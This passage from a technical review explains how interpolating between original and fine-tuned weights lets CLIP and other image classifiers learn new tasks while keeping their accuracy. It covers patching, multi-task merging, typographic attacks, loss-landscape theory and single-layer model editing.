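More complex methods sometimes did better than PAINT. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, gave slightly better trade-offs on MNIST and EuroSAT but worse ones on SUN397. It needs the original training data to estimate which weights matter. OpenAI has not released that data for CLIP, so this test used an open reproduction of the model. Learning without forgetting, which instead penalizes changes in the model's outputs, was at best about as good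 as PAINT. Its results improved further when the weights of the model it produced were interpolated with the original weights.

Another option is mixed training, which continues training on CLIP's image-text pairs while learning the new task. This proved hard with limited hardware because CLIP-style training relies on very large batches. An open CLIP model originally trained with batches of about 32,000 lost ImageNet accuracy when training continued with batches of 1,024 or fewer, even if the new task had no influence on the training. PAINT matched or beat mixed training for this model, but did worse than mixed training for a weaker CLIP model that Ilharco and colleagues had trained themselves on 15 million pairs, with batches of only 512.

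### Accuracy distance to optimal and the effect of model size

How much does it cost to use one blended model instead of two specialized ones? Ilharco and colleagues measure this with the accuracy distance to optimal. Write S(α) for a blend's accuracy on the supported task and P(α) for its accuracy on the patching task. The distance is

D = ½ [max_α S(α) + max_α P(α)] − ½ max_α [S(α) + P(α)]

The first half lets each task have its own best α, as if the user kept two models. The second half requires a single α for both. Here is an invented example:

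| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported task, S | 70 | 70 | 68 | 62 | 50 |
| Patching task, P | 40 | 66 | 84 | 88 | 90 |
| S + P | 110 | 136 | 152 | 150 | 140 |

Two models would average ½(70 + 90) = 80%. The best single model, the blend at α = 0.5, averages ½ · 152 = 76%, so the gap D is 4 points.

D is useful only alongside the gain on the patching task. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, S and P would be the same at every α and D would be zero, so a small D alone does not show that patching worked.

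For CLIP's vision transformers, D shrinks as the models get larger. At α = 0.5, the small ViT-B/32 reached 95.2% on house numbers, but its ImageNet accuracy fell 2.9 points, from 63.4% to 60.5%, while ViT-L/14 lost only 0.2 points. Moving further along the line gained ViT-B/32 another two points on house numbers but lowered its ImageNet accuracy to 47.2%.

A likely reason is that a larger network can fit new data with smaller changes. In larger models, the original and fine-tuned weights pointed in more similar directions, and the two models' representations of images were more similar, as measured by centered kernel alignment.

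Ilharco and colleagues also used PAINT to patch four ResNets from the CLIP family. ResNets are convolutional networks, an older design that builds up a description of an image from small overlapping regions. They were harder to patch than vision transformers of similar size, but larger models did better here too.

### Patching several tasks at once

A user may want one model that handles all nine tasks. Ilharco and colleagues compared three strategies.

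Joint patching pools the training data from all the tasks, fine-tunes once and interpolates once. It requires all the data at the same time.

Sequential patching takes the tasks one after another. After each task, the blended model replaces θ₀ as the starting point for the next.

Parallel patching fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model on each of the k tasks. With θ₁⁽ⁱ⁾ for the weights fine-tuned on task i, the combined model is

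θ_patch = (1 − Σᵢ αᵢ) · θ₀ + Σᵢ αᵢ · θ₁⁽ⁱ⁾

Trying every combination of nine coefficients would take too long, so Ilharco and colleagues gave every task the same coefficient, αᵢ = α/k, and searched over α alone.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and mean accuracy over the nine patching tasks. The sequential patching figures are averages over three task orders.

| Strategy | B/32: ImageNet | B/32: nine tasks | L/14: ImageNet | L/14: nine tasks |
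|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.4 | 45.4 | 75.5 | 60.5 |
| Parallel | 60.1 | 64.8 | 75.1 | 79.3 |
| Sequential | 55.4 | 76.2 | 73.3 | 87.4 |
| Joint | 61.5 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 92.5 |
| Separate models | 63.4 | 88.9 | 75.5 | 93.2 |

Joint patching works best. For ViT-L/14, a single jointly patched model comes within 0.7 points of nine separate models on the new tasks and loses 0.3 points on ImageNet. With half the weight on ImageNet and half on the nine tasks together, the average is 83.8% for joint patching, 80.1% to 80.9% for sequential patching, 77.2% for parallel patching and 68.0% for the unpatched model. A jointly patched ViT-B/32 reaches 74.1% on the same measure, 6.1 points more than the unpatched ViT-L/14, which needs 12 times as much computation per image.

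Sequential patching loses a little accuracy on the old tasks at every step, and these losses add up. ViT-B/32 ended up 8 points worse on ImageNet. Interpolation still helped. On the same half-and-half score, sequential patching left ViT-B/32 11 points above the original model, while fine-tuning on one task after another without interpolating left it 4.6 points below.

The weakness of parallel patching is largely a matter of arithmetic. With equal shares, the formula becomes

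θ_patch = θ₀ + (α/k) · Σᵢ (θ₁⁽ⁱ⁾ − θ₀)

When parallel patching gives nine tasks equal shares, each contributes only a ninth of its weight update, even at α = 1. The results should therefore resemble those of patching on a single task with α of about 0.1, and for some tasks they do. ViT-L/14 scores 47.0% on KITTI and 82.1% on cars when patched on each alone at α = 0.1, compared with 49.6% and 83.1% under parallel patching. Unequal shares can do better. For three pairs of tasks, where Ilharco and colleagues could try all the combinations, the best combination beat equal shares by 2.7 to 4.0 points for ViT-L/14.

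*How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?* (Udandarao, Roth and colleagues, 2024) later covered more tasks, adapting CLIP models to 41 datasets, usually split into 20 successive tasks. Fine-tuning the original model separately on each task and merging all the results, as in parallel patching, did worse than training one model on task after task while replaying earlier data. Performance depended most on which weights each new task started from and which models were combined afterwards. Nine merging techniques, some much more complicated than averaging, performed about equally well. With larger models or more training, merging over time beat a model trained on all the tasks at once, which sequential patching had not done.

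Model size also affects forgetting. *Merging Models on the Fly Without Retraining* (2025) adds fine-tuned CLIP models to a merged model one at a time. ViT-L/14 forgot less than the two smaller models, and its accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 2.6% in a sequence of eight tasks.

### Transfer to unseen classes

A patched CLIP model accepts any class names, so one can test whether patching on some classes improves accuracy on others. Ilharco and colleagues randomly divided the classes of each dataset into two halves, patched ViT-L/14 on one half and tested it on the other. Accuracy on the unseen half rose for all nine datasets, an effect they call broad transfer. The gains ranged from 0.8 points on RESISC45 to 19.4 points. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 87.2% on EuroSAT and from 72.8% to 88.9% on house numbers.

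They also patched on one dataset and tested on another:

| Patched on | Tested on | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | 58.6 | 68.9 | +10.3 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 76.4 | 93.2 | +16.8 |
| EuroSAT | RESISC45 | 71.0 | 69.7 | −1.3 |
| RESISC45 | EuroSAT | 60.2 | 70.4 | +10.2 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 67.7 | 70.8 | +3.1 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 76.4 | 77.5 | +1.1 |
| GTSRB | MTSD | 19.3 | 30.8 | +11.5 |
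| MTSD | GTSRB | 50.6 | 69.8 | +19.2 |

MTSD is another collection of traffic signs. FashionMNIST contains small grey pictures of clothes in the same format as MNIST's digits. MNIST and FashionMNIST share no classes, so the small gains between them must come from something else, perhaps the similar look of the images.

The exception is transfer from EuroSAT to RESISC45. Although both datasets contain overhead images of the ground, learning EuroSAT's ten classes made the model slightly worse at classifying the 45 in RESISC45. The choice of α did not prevent this because it was based only on accuracy on EuroSAT and ImageNet. Transfer in the other direction worked well, possibly because RESISC45 is more varied.

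Zero-shot CLIP is bad at counting the objects in simple computer-generated scenes. Patching ViT-L/14 on scenes with 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects raised its accuracy on scenes with 3, 7 or 10 objects from 59% to more than 99%, and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Typographic attacks

A written word in a picture can make CLIP misclassify the object. If someone sticks a note with the word "dog" on a cat, the model may classify the cat as a dog. Such images are called typographic attacks.

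Ilharco and colleagues tried to fix this with synthetic training data. They added the name of a wrong class to each scene photograph in SUN397, at a random position and in one of three fonts and one of eight colours. They then patched CLIP to name the scene correctly despite the text. The test used 110 photographs of objects with handwritten sticky notes that named other objects. For each photograph, the model had to choose between the object and the written word. None of the objects or words were classes in SUN397.

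Patching raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on the real photographs by 41 points, or about 45 of the 110 pictures, and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than a point. Larger models were more easily fooled before patching, but patching also helped them more. This is a stronger case of transfer than the results on the divided datasets, because the fonts, handwriting and type of picture differed as well as the classes.

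The test set is small, and larger ones now exist. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object with handwritten notes. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 99.1% with the writing covered and 40.1% with it visible. Across 99 image-text models, the notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points. Digitally printed words mostly fooled the models on the same pictures as handwritten words did. This makes it more plausible that training on synthetic attacks would help with real attacks, but Westerhoff and colleagues did not patch any models.

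Their comparison also suggests that there are remedies besides patching. A ViT-B/16 trained with SigLIP, a later variant of CLIP's training method, still scored 81.4% with the notes visible. Among ten models of that size from a single project, accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 91.8% depending on the training data.

### Re-tests and extensions from 2026

In the original PAINT experiments, fine-tuning was short and the text encoder was frozen. Lösche, Büyüktaş and colleagues tested PAINT on ViT-L/14 under harsher conditions in *On the Effectiveness of Adaptation Strategies for VLM-Based Federated Learning* (2026). They trained longer, updated both encoders, and divided the satellite images among eight simulated participants, one per country. Each participant trained its own copy of the model, and a server repeatedly averaged the copies.

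This fine-tuning nearly wiped out the model's older abilities, cutting its ImageNet accuracy from 75.6% to 7.8%. Interpolation could not reverse the loss as it had for Ilharco and colleagues. After full training, even blends with a small α lost more than one percentage point on ImageNet. Blends from shorter training runs gave a better compromise between the new task and the old ones.

Freezing the text encoder probably matters a lot. With the same training settings, updating only the image encoder left ImageNet accuracy at 63.1%, a large loss but far from a collapse. Lösche and colleagues report interpolation results only for the model with both encoders trained, so it is unclear how well PAINT would have worked with only the image encoder trained.

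They also tested LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to some of them. LoRA learned the satellite task about as well as full fine-tuning and kept 75.1% accuracy on ImageNet without interpolation. But its accuracy on RESISC45 fell from 69.2% to 40.4%, a loss that testing on ImageNet alone would have missed.

Interpolation did better in a smaller experiment. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on 1,600 EuroSAT images, with a trainable last layer for the new classes, and measured how much of its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 remained. The fine-tuned model kept 43.9% of the original accuracy. The blend at α = 0.5 kept 90.8% and scored 94.5% on EuroSAT, not far below the 97.2% of full fine-tuning. LoRA was about even with the blend, keeping 86.4% of the CIFAR-100 accuracy and scoring 95.2% on EuroSAT. Since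 the original model scored 61.3% on CIFAR-100, keeping 90.8% of that is a loss of between 5 and 6 points. This is well short of PAINT's results with ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, as expected from a small model.

Both of these studies used the original CLIP designs. Interpolation has also been used on newer image encoders, but for other purposes. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026) fine-tunes SigLIP2 to search for fashion products. The final model blends the original and fine-tuned weights using the α that scored best on the evaluation benchmarks, so its reported scores are probably somewhat optimistic. Because the task is retrieval, the results don't show how well SigLIP2 would keep its ImageNet accuracy after learning to read house numbers.

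Another extension, *MERGETUNE* (2026), trains a fine-tuned CLIP model further to find new weights from which error stays low along straight lines to both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned weights. PAINT does no such training and relies on finding a good model on the line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights.

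## Why models on the line between the two stay accurate

Interpolating the weights of two networks does not guarantee a working classifier. Each layer takes the output of the layer below as input, so interpolation also combines the early layers of one network with the late layers of the other, and nobody trained those combinations.

### Cross terms

The problem already appears in a network with two layers and no σ between them. Let A be the weights of its first layer and B those of its second, so that the output is BAx. Blending an original model (A₀, B₀) with a fine-tuned one (A₁, B₁) gives

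[(1 − α)B₀ + αB₁][(1 − α)A₀ + αA₁]x = (1 − α)²B₀A₀x + α²B₁A₁x + α(1 − α)(B₀A₁ + B₁A₀)x

At α = 0.5, the outputs of the two trained networks, B₀A₀x and B₁A₁x, each make up only a quarter of the interpolated network's output. The other half consists of cross terms, in which one network's second layer processes the output of the other's first layer.

Cross terms can make the interpolated network's output wrong. Suppose two-layer linear networks with one weight per layer have weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both compute the identity, since 1 · 1 · x = x and (−1) · (−1) · x = x. Their midpoint has weights (0, 0) and outputs zero for every input.

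A large network's weights can be rearranged in many ways that leave its output unchanged. For example, reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, has no effect on the output. Two separately trained networks may therefore have learned similar features but store them in different units. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) reports that removing these symmetries from the network design substantially improves interpolation between trained networks. Fine-tuning largely avoids this mismatch because the fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of the original, with every unit in the same place.

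### When blending weights is like averaging outputs

Write ΔA = A₁ − A₀ and ΔB = B₁ − B₀ for the weight updates of the two layers. Subtracting the weighted average of the two networks' outputs from the blend's output leaves

blend − output average = −α(1 − α) · ΔB · ΔA · x

The gap is proportional to the product of the two weight changes, so it is small when both changes are small. If fine-tuning changes the weights from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1.1), the outputs are x and 1.32x, which average 1.16x. The midpoint weights, 1.1 and 1.05, give 1.155x, so the gap is only 0.005x. In the example with (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both weights change by −2, and the gap is x, as large as the output of either model.

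If only the last layer changed, then ΔA = 0 and the gap disappears, as it does for WiSE-FT with last-layer fine-tuning.

Now suppose that only layer l changed, somewhere in the middle. Its input h is the same in both models, because the layers below it are the same. With W_l and W′_l for its weights before and after fine-tuning,

[(1 − α)W_l + αW′_l]h = (1 − α)W_l h + αW′_l h

The layer's pre-activations, the numbers that go into σ, therefore interpolate exactly, but the outputs of σ generally do not. Suppose σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and a unit's pre-activation is −2 before fine-tuning and 2 after. The unit's outputs are then 0 and 2, which average to 1, but the blend at α = 0.5 has a pre-activation of 0 and outputs 0. The layers above then receive values that neither model produced. Changing a single layer rules out cross terms between updated layers but does not guarantee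 an accurate blend, so the method has to be tested experimentally, as described in the section "Changing and interpolating a single layer".

When every layer changes, the argument depends on the size of the weight update Δ = θ₁ − θ₀. For a small update, the scores f change almost linearly with the weights:

f(θ₀ + αΔ) ≈ f(θ₀) + α∇f(θ₀) · Δ

If this held exactly along the whole line, setting α = 1 would give ∇f(θ₀) · Δ = f(θ₁) − f(θ₀), and the right-hand side would become (1 − α)f(θ₀) + αf(θ₁), the average of the outputs. Wortsman and colleagues prove this as a proposition. The next term of the expansion gives the approximate error for each class score,

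−½α(1 − α) · ΔᵀHΔ

where H contains the score's second derivatives at θ₀. Halving the weight update cuts this error to a quarter.

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan et al., 2023) gives the expansion for a two-layer network in which σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Near the pretrained weights, weight averaging and output averaging differ by a product of the two layers' updates, as in the linear example, plus a small error from units that switch on or off.

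In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) measured how far fine-tuning moves the weights of networks pretrained on ImageNet. After fine-tuning on clip art, the weights were at a distance of 157 (the square root of the summed squared differences) from the pretrained ones. A network trained on the same clip art from random weights was 812 away. Fine-tuned weights stay comparatively close, but this does not prove that they stay close enough for the first-order approximation to be accurate. In practice, Wortsman and colleagues did see differences between averaging weights and averaging outputs.

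### Linear mode connectivity and the shared starting point

Experiments can also test the line between two networks directly. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define the error barrier between weights θ_A and θ_B as

max_α E((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − ½[E(θ_A) + E(θ_B)]

where E is the error rate. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is about zero. In practice, Frankle and colleagues accept anything below 2 percentage points.

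In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a network from the same weights, but showed each copy the training images in a different order and with different random distortions. When the copies split at the random starting weights, all but the smallest network had a large barrier, meaning that error rose to the level of random guessing on the line between the two copies' weights. The barrier disappeared if the copies shared an early part of their training. Sharing the first 3% was enough for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, while a ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed 20%.

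The shared early training explains the result, not the shorter time that copies have to drift apart when they split later. When Frankle and colleagues gave every copy a full-length training run after the split on CIFAR-10, the barriers were the same.

Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network have a long period of training in common. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained network twice on a new task, such as classifying chest X-rays, photographs or quick drawings, and found no barrier, meaning no drop in performance along the line between the two results. Two networks trained on the new task from random weights did have a barrier between them, even if they started from the same random weights.

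*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) adds evidence from transformers, which include CLIP's ViT image encoders. The study reset some or all of a network's weights to random values before further training. Resetting only the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, left the networks linearly connected. Resetting the whole network broke the connection on ImageNet, even after an extensive search for the best match between the two networks' attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer).

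Neyshabur and colleagues interpolated between two models fine-tuned on the same task, whereas WiSE-FT and PAINT interpolate between a fine-tuned model and the original, which never trained on the task. An ordinary pretrained network has no last layer for the new classes, so the original model's accuracy on them can be measured only if it can classify zero-shot, as CLIP can. The earlier experiments make the high accuracy along WiSE-FT's line less surprising, but it is a separate finding.

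Some later papers present this as more settled than it is. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) calls the finding of Neyshabur and colleagues a theorem and derives linear mode connectivity from it. The proof nearly assumes its conclusion, because it takes the region of low loss around the pretrained weights to be approximately convex, meaning the region contains the straight line between any two of its points.

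Models on the line don't always stay accurate. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights can end up in a few separate regions, and that models in the same region tend to generalize similarly. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), the loss barrier between fine-tuned language models grew with training time, although it stayed below 0.35 even for heavily overfitted models, possibly because they were fine-tuned with LoRA.

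An illustration in *MERGETUNE* places CLIP's zero-shot and fine-tuned models in separate minima with no low-loss path between them. That conflicts with the smooth curves Wortsman and colleagues measured on ImageNet. Both may be right for different fine-tuning runs. For example, when Lösche and colleagues fine-tuned both of CLIP's encoders for a long time, even blends close to the original model lost accuracy on ImageNet.

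### Monotone linear interpolation

A related property, monotone linear interpolation, holds when the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) never rises along the line from a network's starting weights (α = 0) to its trained weights (α = 1). Goodfellow and colleagues first observed this in 2014, for networks trained from random weights.

One case is easy to prove. If only the last layer changes, the class scores are linear in α. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is a convex function of the scores, so the loss L is convex in α:

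L(α) ≤ (1 − α)L(0) + αL(1)

When only the last layer is fine-tuned, the loss is convex along the line between the two models, so a blend's loss never exceeds the weighted average of their losses. This holds for any set of images, including sketches and blurred photographs. If training also reached the lowest training loss on the line, at α = 1, that loss can only fall or stay level as α rises from 0 to 1. The bound on loss does not directly guarantee a blend's accuracy, which depends only on which class has the highest score.

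*Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Lucas, Bae and colleagues, 2021) proves a weaker result for networks in which all the layers change. As α goes from 0 to 1, the network's output traces a curve. If the curve ends at the correct output and turns by less than 90 degrees in total, the squared error falls all the way. The paper also proves that the error falls all the way in sufficiently wide networks with high probability, because their weights hardly move during training.

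In the same paper, Lucas and colleagues show that the property can fail even in networks that train successfully. They trained small classifiers on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, some with batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network. With batch normalization and plain gradient descent, the loss never rose along the line at learning rates up to 0.1, but it rose for 83% of the networks at 1.0. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, it rose for 68% of the networks at 0.003 and for all of them at 0.03. The failures were associated with long distances between the starting and final weights, and networks whose weights had moved only a short way consistently had the property.

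Brown and colleagues suspect that this is why failures are rare in fine-tuning and editing, where people usually limit how far the weights move. WiSE-FT fits this idea. Wortsman and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, but their learning rate was 3·10⁻⁵, a hundredth of the rate at which most of the Adam networks with batch normalization failed.

Monotone linear interpolation is still weaker than what WiSE-FT needs. A randomly initialized network is inaccurate, so a steady fall in loss from there to the trained network is little evidence that the midpoint between two accurate networks is also accurate. Lucas and colleagues found no barriers between random weights and trained ones, even when the random weights came from an unrelated run, but they did find barriers between separately trained networks.

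In fine-tuning, the term usually refers to accuracy that rises steadily on the new task and falls steadily on the old one. Brown and colleagues observed this pattern when they changed only one layer. The pattern is only approximate, since WiSE-FT's accuracy on ImageNet peaks before α reaches 1.

### Why a blend can beat both models

The absence of a barrier explains why a blend is not much worse than the two models, but not why it is sometimes better than both. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), a speech-recognition model fine-tuned on Turkish got steadily worse as its weights moved back toward the original, so no blend beat the fine-tuned model.

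Neyshabur and colleagues conjecture that training tends to stop near the edge of a region of low loss, so that a point between two solutions lies closer to the centre and generalizes better. Wortsman and colleagues mention this idea but leave open the region's shape and how error on ImageNet relates to error under distribution shift.

Wortsman and colleagues found more direct evidence that the two models make different mistakes. They counted the images that exactly one model classified correctly and found many in both ImageNet and the shifted test sets. These differences make an improvement possible, but the interpolated model still has to match the correct model's prediction when the two disagree.

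Confidence can decide this. Suppose the zero-shot model scores "lemon" above "orange" by a margin m₀, and the fine-tuned model scores "orange" above "lemon" by m₁. If the blend averages their scores, "lemon" beats "orange" when

(1 − α)m₀ > αm₁

When only the last layer is fine-tuned, blending the weights equally (α = 0.5) is the same as averaging the two models' scores. If the models disagree, the blend predicts the class chosen by the model with the larger margin between its top two scores, unless a third class has a higher average score than both models' choices. Wortsman and colleagues found that the average margin was larger for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and for the zero-shot model under distribution shift. When the two disagreed, the blend matched the fine-tuned model more often on ImageNet and the zero-shot model more often on the shifted datasets. The exception was ImageNet-V2,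 which closely resembles ImageNet.

Lin and colleagues found a less favourable pattern after fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 end to end. The fine-tuned model classified only 37% of ImageNet-A correctly, but its average confidence, measured as the probability of the predicted class, was above 70%. Among ImageNet-R images that only one of the two models classified correctly, the blend got fewer right than the better model did. They attribute this to the fine-tuned model's overconfidence, which lets it dominate the blend even when it is wrong.

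The blend's improvement on ImageNet-R therefore had to come from other images, and much of it came from images that both models had misclassified. For example, one model might give the classes dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, while the other gives them 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The first predicts "cow" and the second "camel", but the averages are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the blend predicts "dog". A brown dog on grass could produce such scores if one model relies on the background and the other on the colour of the fur.

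Averaging two models' scores cannot turn two correct predictions into a wrong one, because if both models give the correct class the highest score, so does their average. When the weights were averaged instead, both models were right and the blend was wrong on about 0.5% of the images in each dataset. Lin and colleagues take this as an estimate of how many predictions change merely because networks are nonlinear, and subtract it when they count the mistakes that blending corrected. A substantial number of corrected mistakes remained, especially under distribution shift.

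One explanation is that the models rely on different unreliable cues, which seldom all point to the same wrong class. An experiment tested this on images of digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of every patch matched the digit, but in testing each match could fail. When the probability of failure was 0.8, two separately trained networks had accuracies of 48.6% and 49.3%. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 55.3%, and averaging the outputs of 16 networks gave 64.9%. Averaging did not help when all the patches had the same colour, which left only one cue to learn. These results support the explanation for output averaging, but the experiment did not test weight averaging.

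Lin and colleagues analyze weight averaging with a simplified mathematical model in which each classifier selects some features of the image and then weighs them. If both classifiers use a feature, averaging their outputs makes it count twice as much as a feature that only one uses. Averaging their weights makes it count four times as much, because the selection and the weighing each contribute a factor of two. This helps if the shared features are mostly reliable. In one simulation with two classifiers whose accuracies were 94.3% and 93.9%, averaging outputs gave 98.9% accuracy and averaging weights gave 99.9%. These results are proved only for the simplified model, and whether CLIP works the same way is a hypothesis.

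If this account is right, reducing the fine-tuned model's overconfidence should improve the blend. Lin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning CLIP with softened labels and mixtures of pairs of images. Blending the resulting model with the original gave an average accuracy of 64.9% on the five natural shifts, up from 63.0% for ordinary WiSE-FT, with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. Because the new fine-tuned model was also better on its own, they then tried only scaling down the weights of the ordinary fine-tuned model before averaging. This nearly matched the improvement, which suggests that much of it came from balancing the two models' confidence.

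The simplified model also predicts that averaging can hurt if one of the two classifiers has learned no reliable features. Results on the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP is weak, are mixed. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found that blending at α = 0.5 made all the fine-tuning methods it compared worse on iWildCam but better on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong. In the original WiSE-FT experiments, however, blending improved the larger CLIP model on iWildCam.

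## Changing and interpolating a single layer

PAINT changes every layer of CLIP's image encoder, even when only one narrow fault needs correcting. Model editing methods aim for smaller corrections, and many alter just one layer. Researchers had mostly judged such edits by accuracy on clean images, both those the edit was meant to fix and those from the original task. Brown and colleagues also measured robustness and found that editing usually reduces it somewhat. They then tried to limit the loss by interpolating the one layer that had changed.

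### Editing a classifier to recognise vehicles on snow

The main example comes from *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021), which proposes a method for editing classifiers. A classifier may learn to use the road as a cue for "car", and then do worse when snow covers the road. To make training data for an edit, Santurkar and colleagues took ImageNet photographs and replaced the road with snow texture using style transfer, which repaints part of a picture in the style of another. Each training example consists of the original photograph x, its snowy version x′ and the label y. The test images are real Flickr photographs of vehicles on snow.

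Pairs like this allow a kind of training that doesn't use the label. Write f_≤l(x) for the output of layer l when the network processes x. If the snowy picture produces the same output at layer l as the original, all the later layers receive the same input and the prediction must be the same. One can therefore train the network to reduce

‖f_≤l(x) − f_≤l(x′)‖²

Brown and colleagues call this aim "output collision". If an edit achieves it perfectly, the model gives the truck on snow the same label it gave the truck on tarmac, even if that label is wrong.

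They compared several ways of changing the weights:

| Method | What it changes | Training aim |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All layers | Correct labels |
| Global fine-tuning from layer l forward | Layer l and all later layers | Correct labels |
| Global fine-tuning for output collision | Layer l and all earlier layers | Output collision |
| Local fine-tuning | Layer l | Either |
| Rewriting | Layer l, by a low-rank update | Output collision |
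| Direct low-rank editing | Layer l, by a low-rank update | Output collision |

The classifiers were a convolutional network (VGG16) and a vision transformer (ViT), both trained on ImageNet. In separate experiments on digits and driving scenes, Brown and colleagues used CLIP ViT-L/14.

*Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) also uses snow to test editing. It measures how a model's internal vector for a class changes when the model adapts to snowy pictures, subtracts the change for ordinary pictures of that class, and uses the difference to suppress snow features. The edited classifier improved on the unedited one by 10–20%.

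### Low-rank edits

The last two methods in the table restrict the update within the layer as well. They replace W_l with W_l + UVᵀ, where U and V are matrices with very few columns. With one column each, u and v, the layer's response to an input h becomes

(W_l + uvᵀ)h = W_l h + u(vᵀh)

A rank-one update adds the matrix uvᵀ to a layer's weights. For an input h, this adds the vector u to the layer's output in proportion to vᵀh, which measures how strongly h contains the pattern v. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-one update has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million for an unrestricted update.

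Rewriting and direct low-rank editing differ in how they choose v. Rewriting treats the layer as a memory that stores pairs of inputs (keys) and outputs (values). *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) describes the task as a constrained least squares problem: create a new pair while preserving the established ones. Suppose k is the key for snow, and h₁, …, h_N are the layer's inputs on ordinary images. The edit changes the layer's outputs on those images by a total of

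Σᵢ ‖u(vᵀhᵢ)‖² = ‖u‖² · vᵀCv, where C = Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ

For a fixed response to snow, vᵀk = 1, this disturbance is smallest when v is proportional to C⁻¹k. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, and ordinary images activate the first heavily and the second hardly at all, so that C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. If snow activates both equally, k = (1, 1), then C⁻¹k = (0.01, 1), and the edit responds almost entirely to the second input, which ordinary images rarely activate. Once v is set, gradient descent only has to find u.

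Direct low-rank editing, which Brown and colleagues introduced, skips this calculation and trains both u and v by gradient descent. It is simpler than rewriting and doesn't need the matrix C, which can be very large. Comparing the two methods also tests why rewriting works. If both work equally well, the low rank alone is responsible, and the theory of keys and values adds little. Brown and colleagues conclude that much of rewriting's effectiveness comes from the low rank alone, although one of their own robustness results, described below, doesn't fit this conclusion well.

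### Two penalties for robustness

An edited model can lose robustness on its original task, on the images the edit was meant to fix, or on both. Brown and colleagues define a penalty for each:

P_orig = Acc(edited model, shifted original images) − Acc(original model, shifted original images)

P_edit = Acc(edited model, shifted edit images) − Acc(edited model, clean edit images)

Both are changes in accuracy, so a negative number is a loss. The first compares two models on the same images. The second compares one model on two sets of images, and this makes it harder to interpret, as an invented example shows:

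| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet, blurred | Vehicles on snow | Vehicles on snow, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Edited | 71 | 47 | 80 | 55 |

Here P_orig = 47 − 50 = −3 and P_edit = 55 − 80 = −25. Almost any classifier does worse on corrupted images, so a negative P_edit is expected. The original model also loses 20 points when the snow pictures are blurred, and the edited model is still 15 points better than the original on the blurred ones. P_edit is more useful for comparing editing methods, but even then, a method that does very well on the clean pictures can drop by more points.

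P_orig has its own weakness, since it doesn't distinguish a loss of robustness from a general loss of accuracy. If the edited model's accuracy had also fallen by 3 points on clean ImageNet, the P_orig of −3 would not indicate a particular problem with blur.

Brown and colleagues measured the penalties on 136 synthetic editing tasks similar to the snow example. For each task, a segmentation model found one of 17 concepts, such as mountains, roads or grass, in ImageNet pictures, and style transfer repainted it in one of eight styles, such as autumn trees, graffiti or gravel. The researchers corrupted each task's validation images in 19 ways at five severities, using the code that produced ImageNet-C.

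All the methods had negative penalties. On corrupted images from the editing tasks, three methods ranked in the same order for VGG16 and the ViT. Rewriting lost the least of the three, followed by global fine-tuning for output collision and then global fine-tuning from layer l forward. Full fine-tuning showed no common trend across the two networks. Direct low-rank editing did badly on both, even though it restricts the update as much as rewriting does, so low rank alone evidently doesn't make an edit robust. Rewriting's more careful choice of v may help, but the experiment didn't test that separately.

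Brown and colleagues compared rewriting with local fine-tuning for output collision on the original task, using VGG16 and ImageNet-C. Rewriting lost less accuracy at every corruption severity. Both methods change only one layer, so the result is about how to update a layer rather than how many layers to update. The paper's conclusion presents it as an advantage over full fine-tuning, which this comparison did not include.

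Brown and colleagues disclose that the synthetic tasks also have a flaw, because they made the training pictures from ImageNet validation photographs, the same ones that ImageNet-C corrupts. The overlap is small, averaging 0.215% of the validation set per edit (about 110 of the 50,000 photographs) and reaching 1.04% (about 520) in the worst case. Training on some test photographs should, if anything, make the edited models look better on ImageNet-C, so the overlap can't explain why they got worse.

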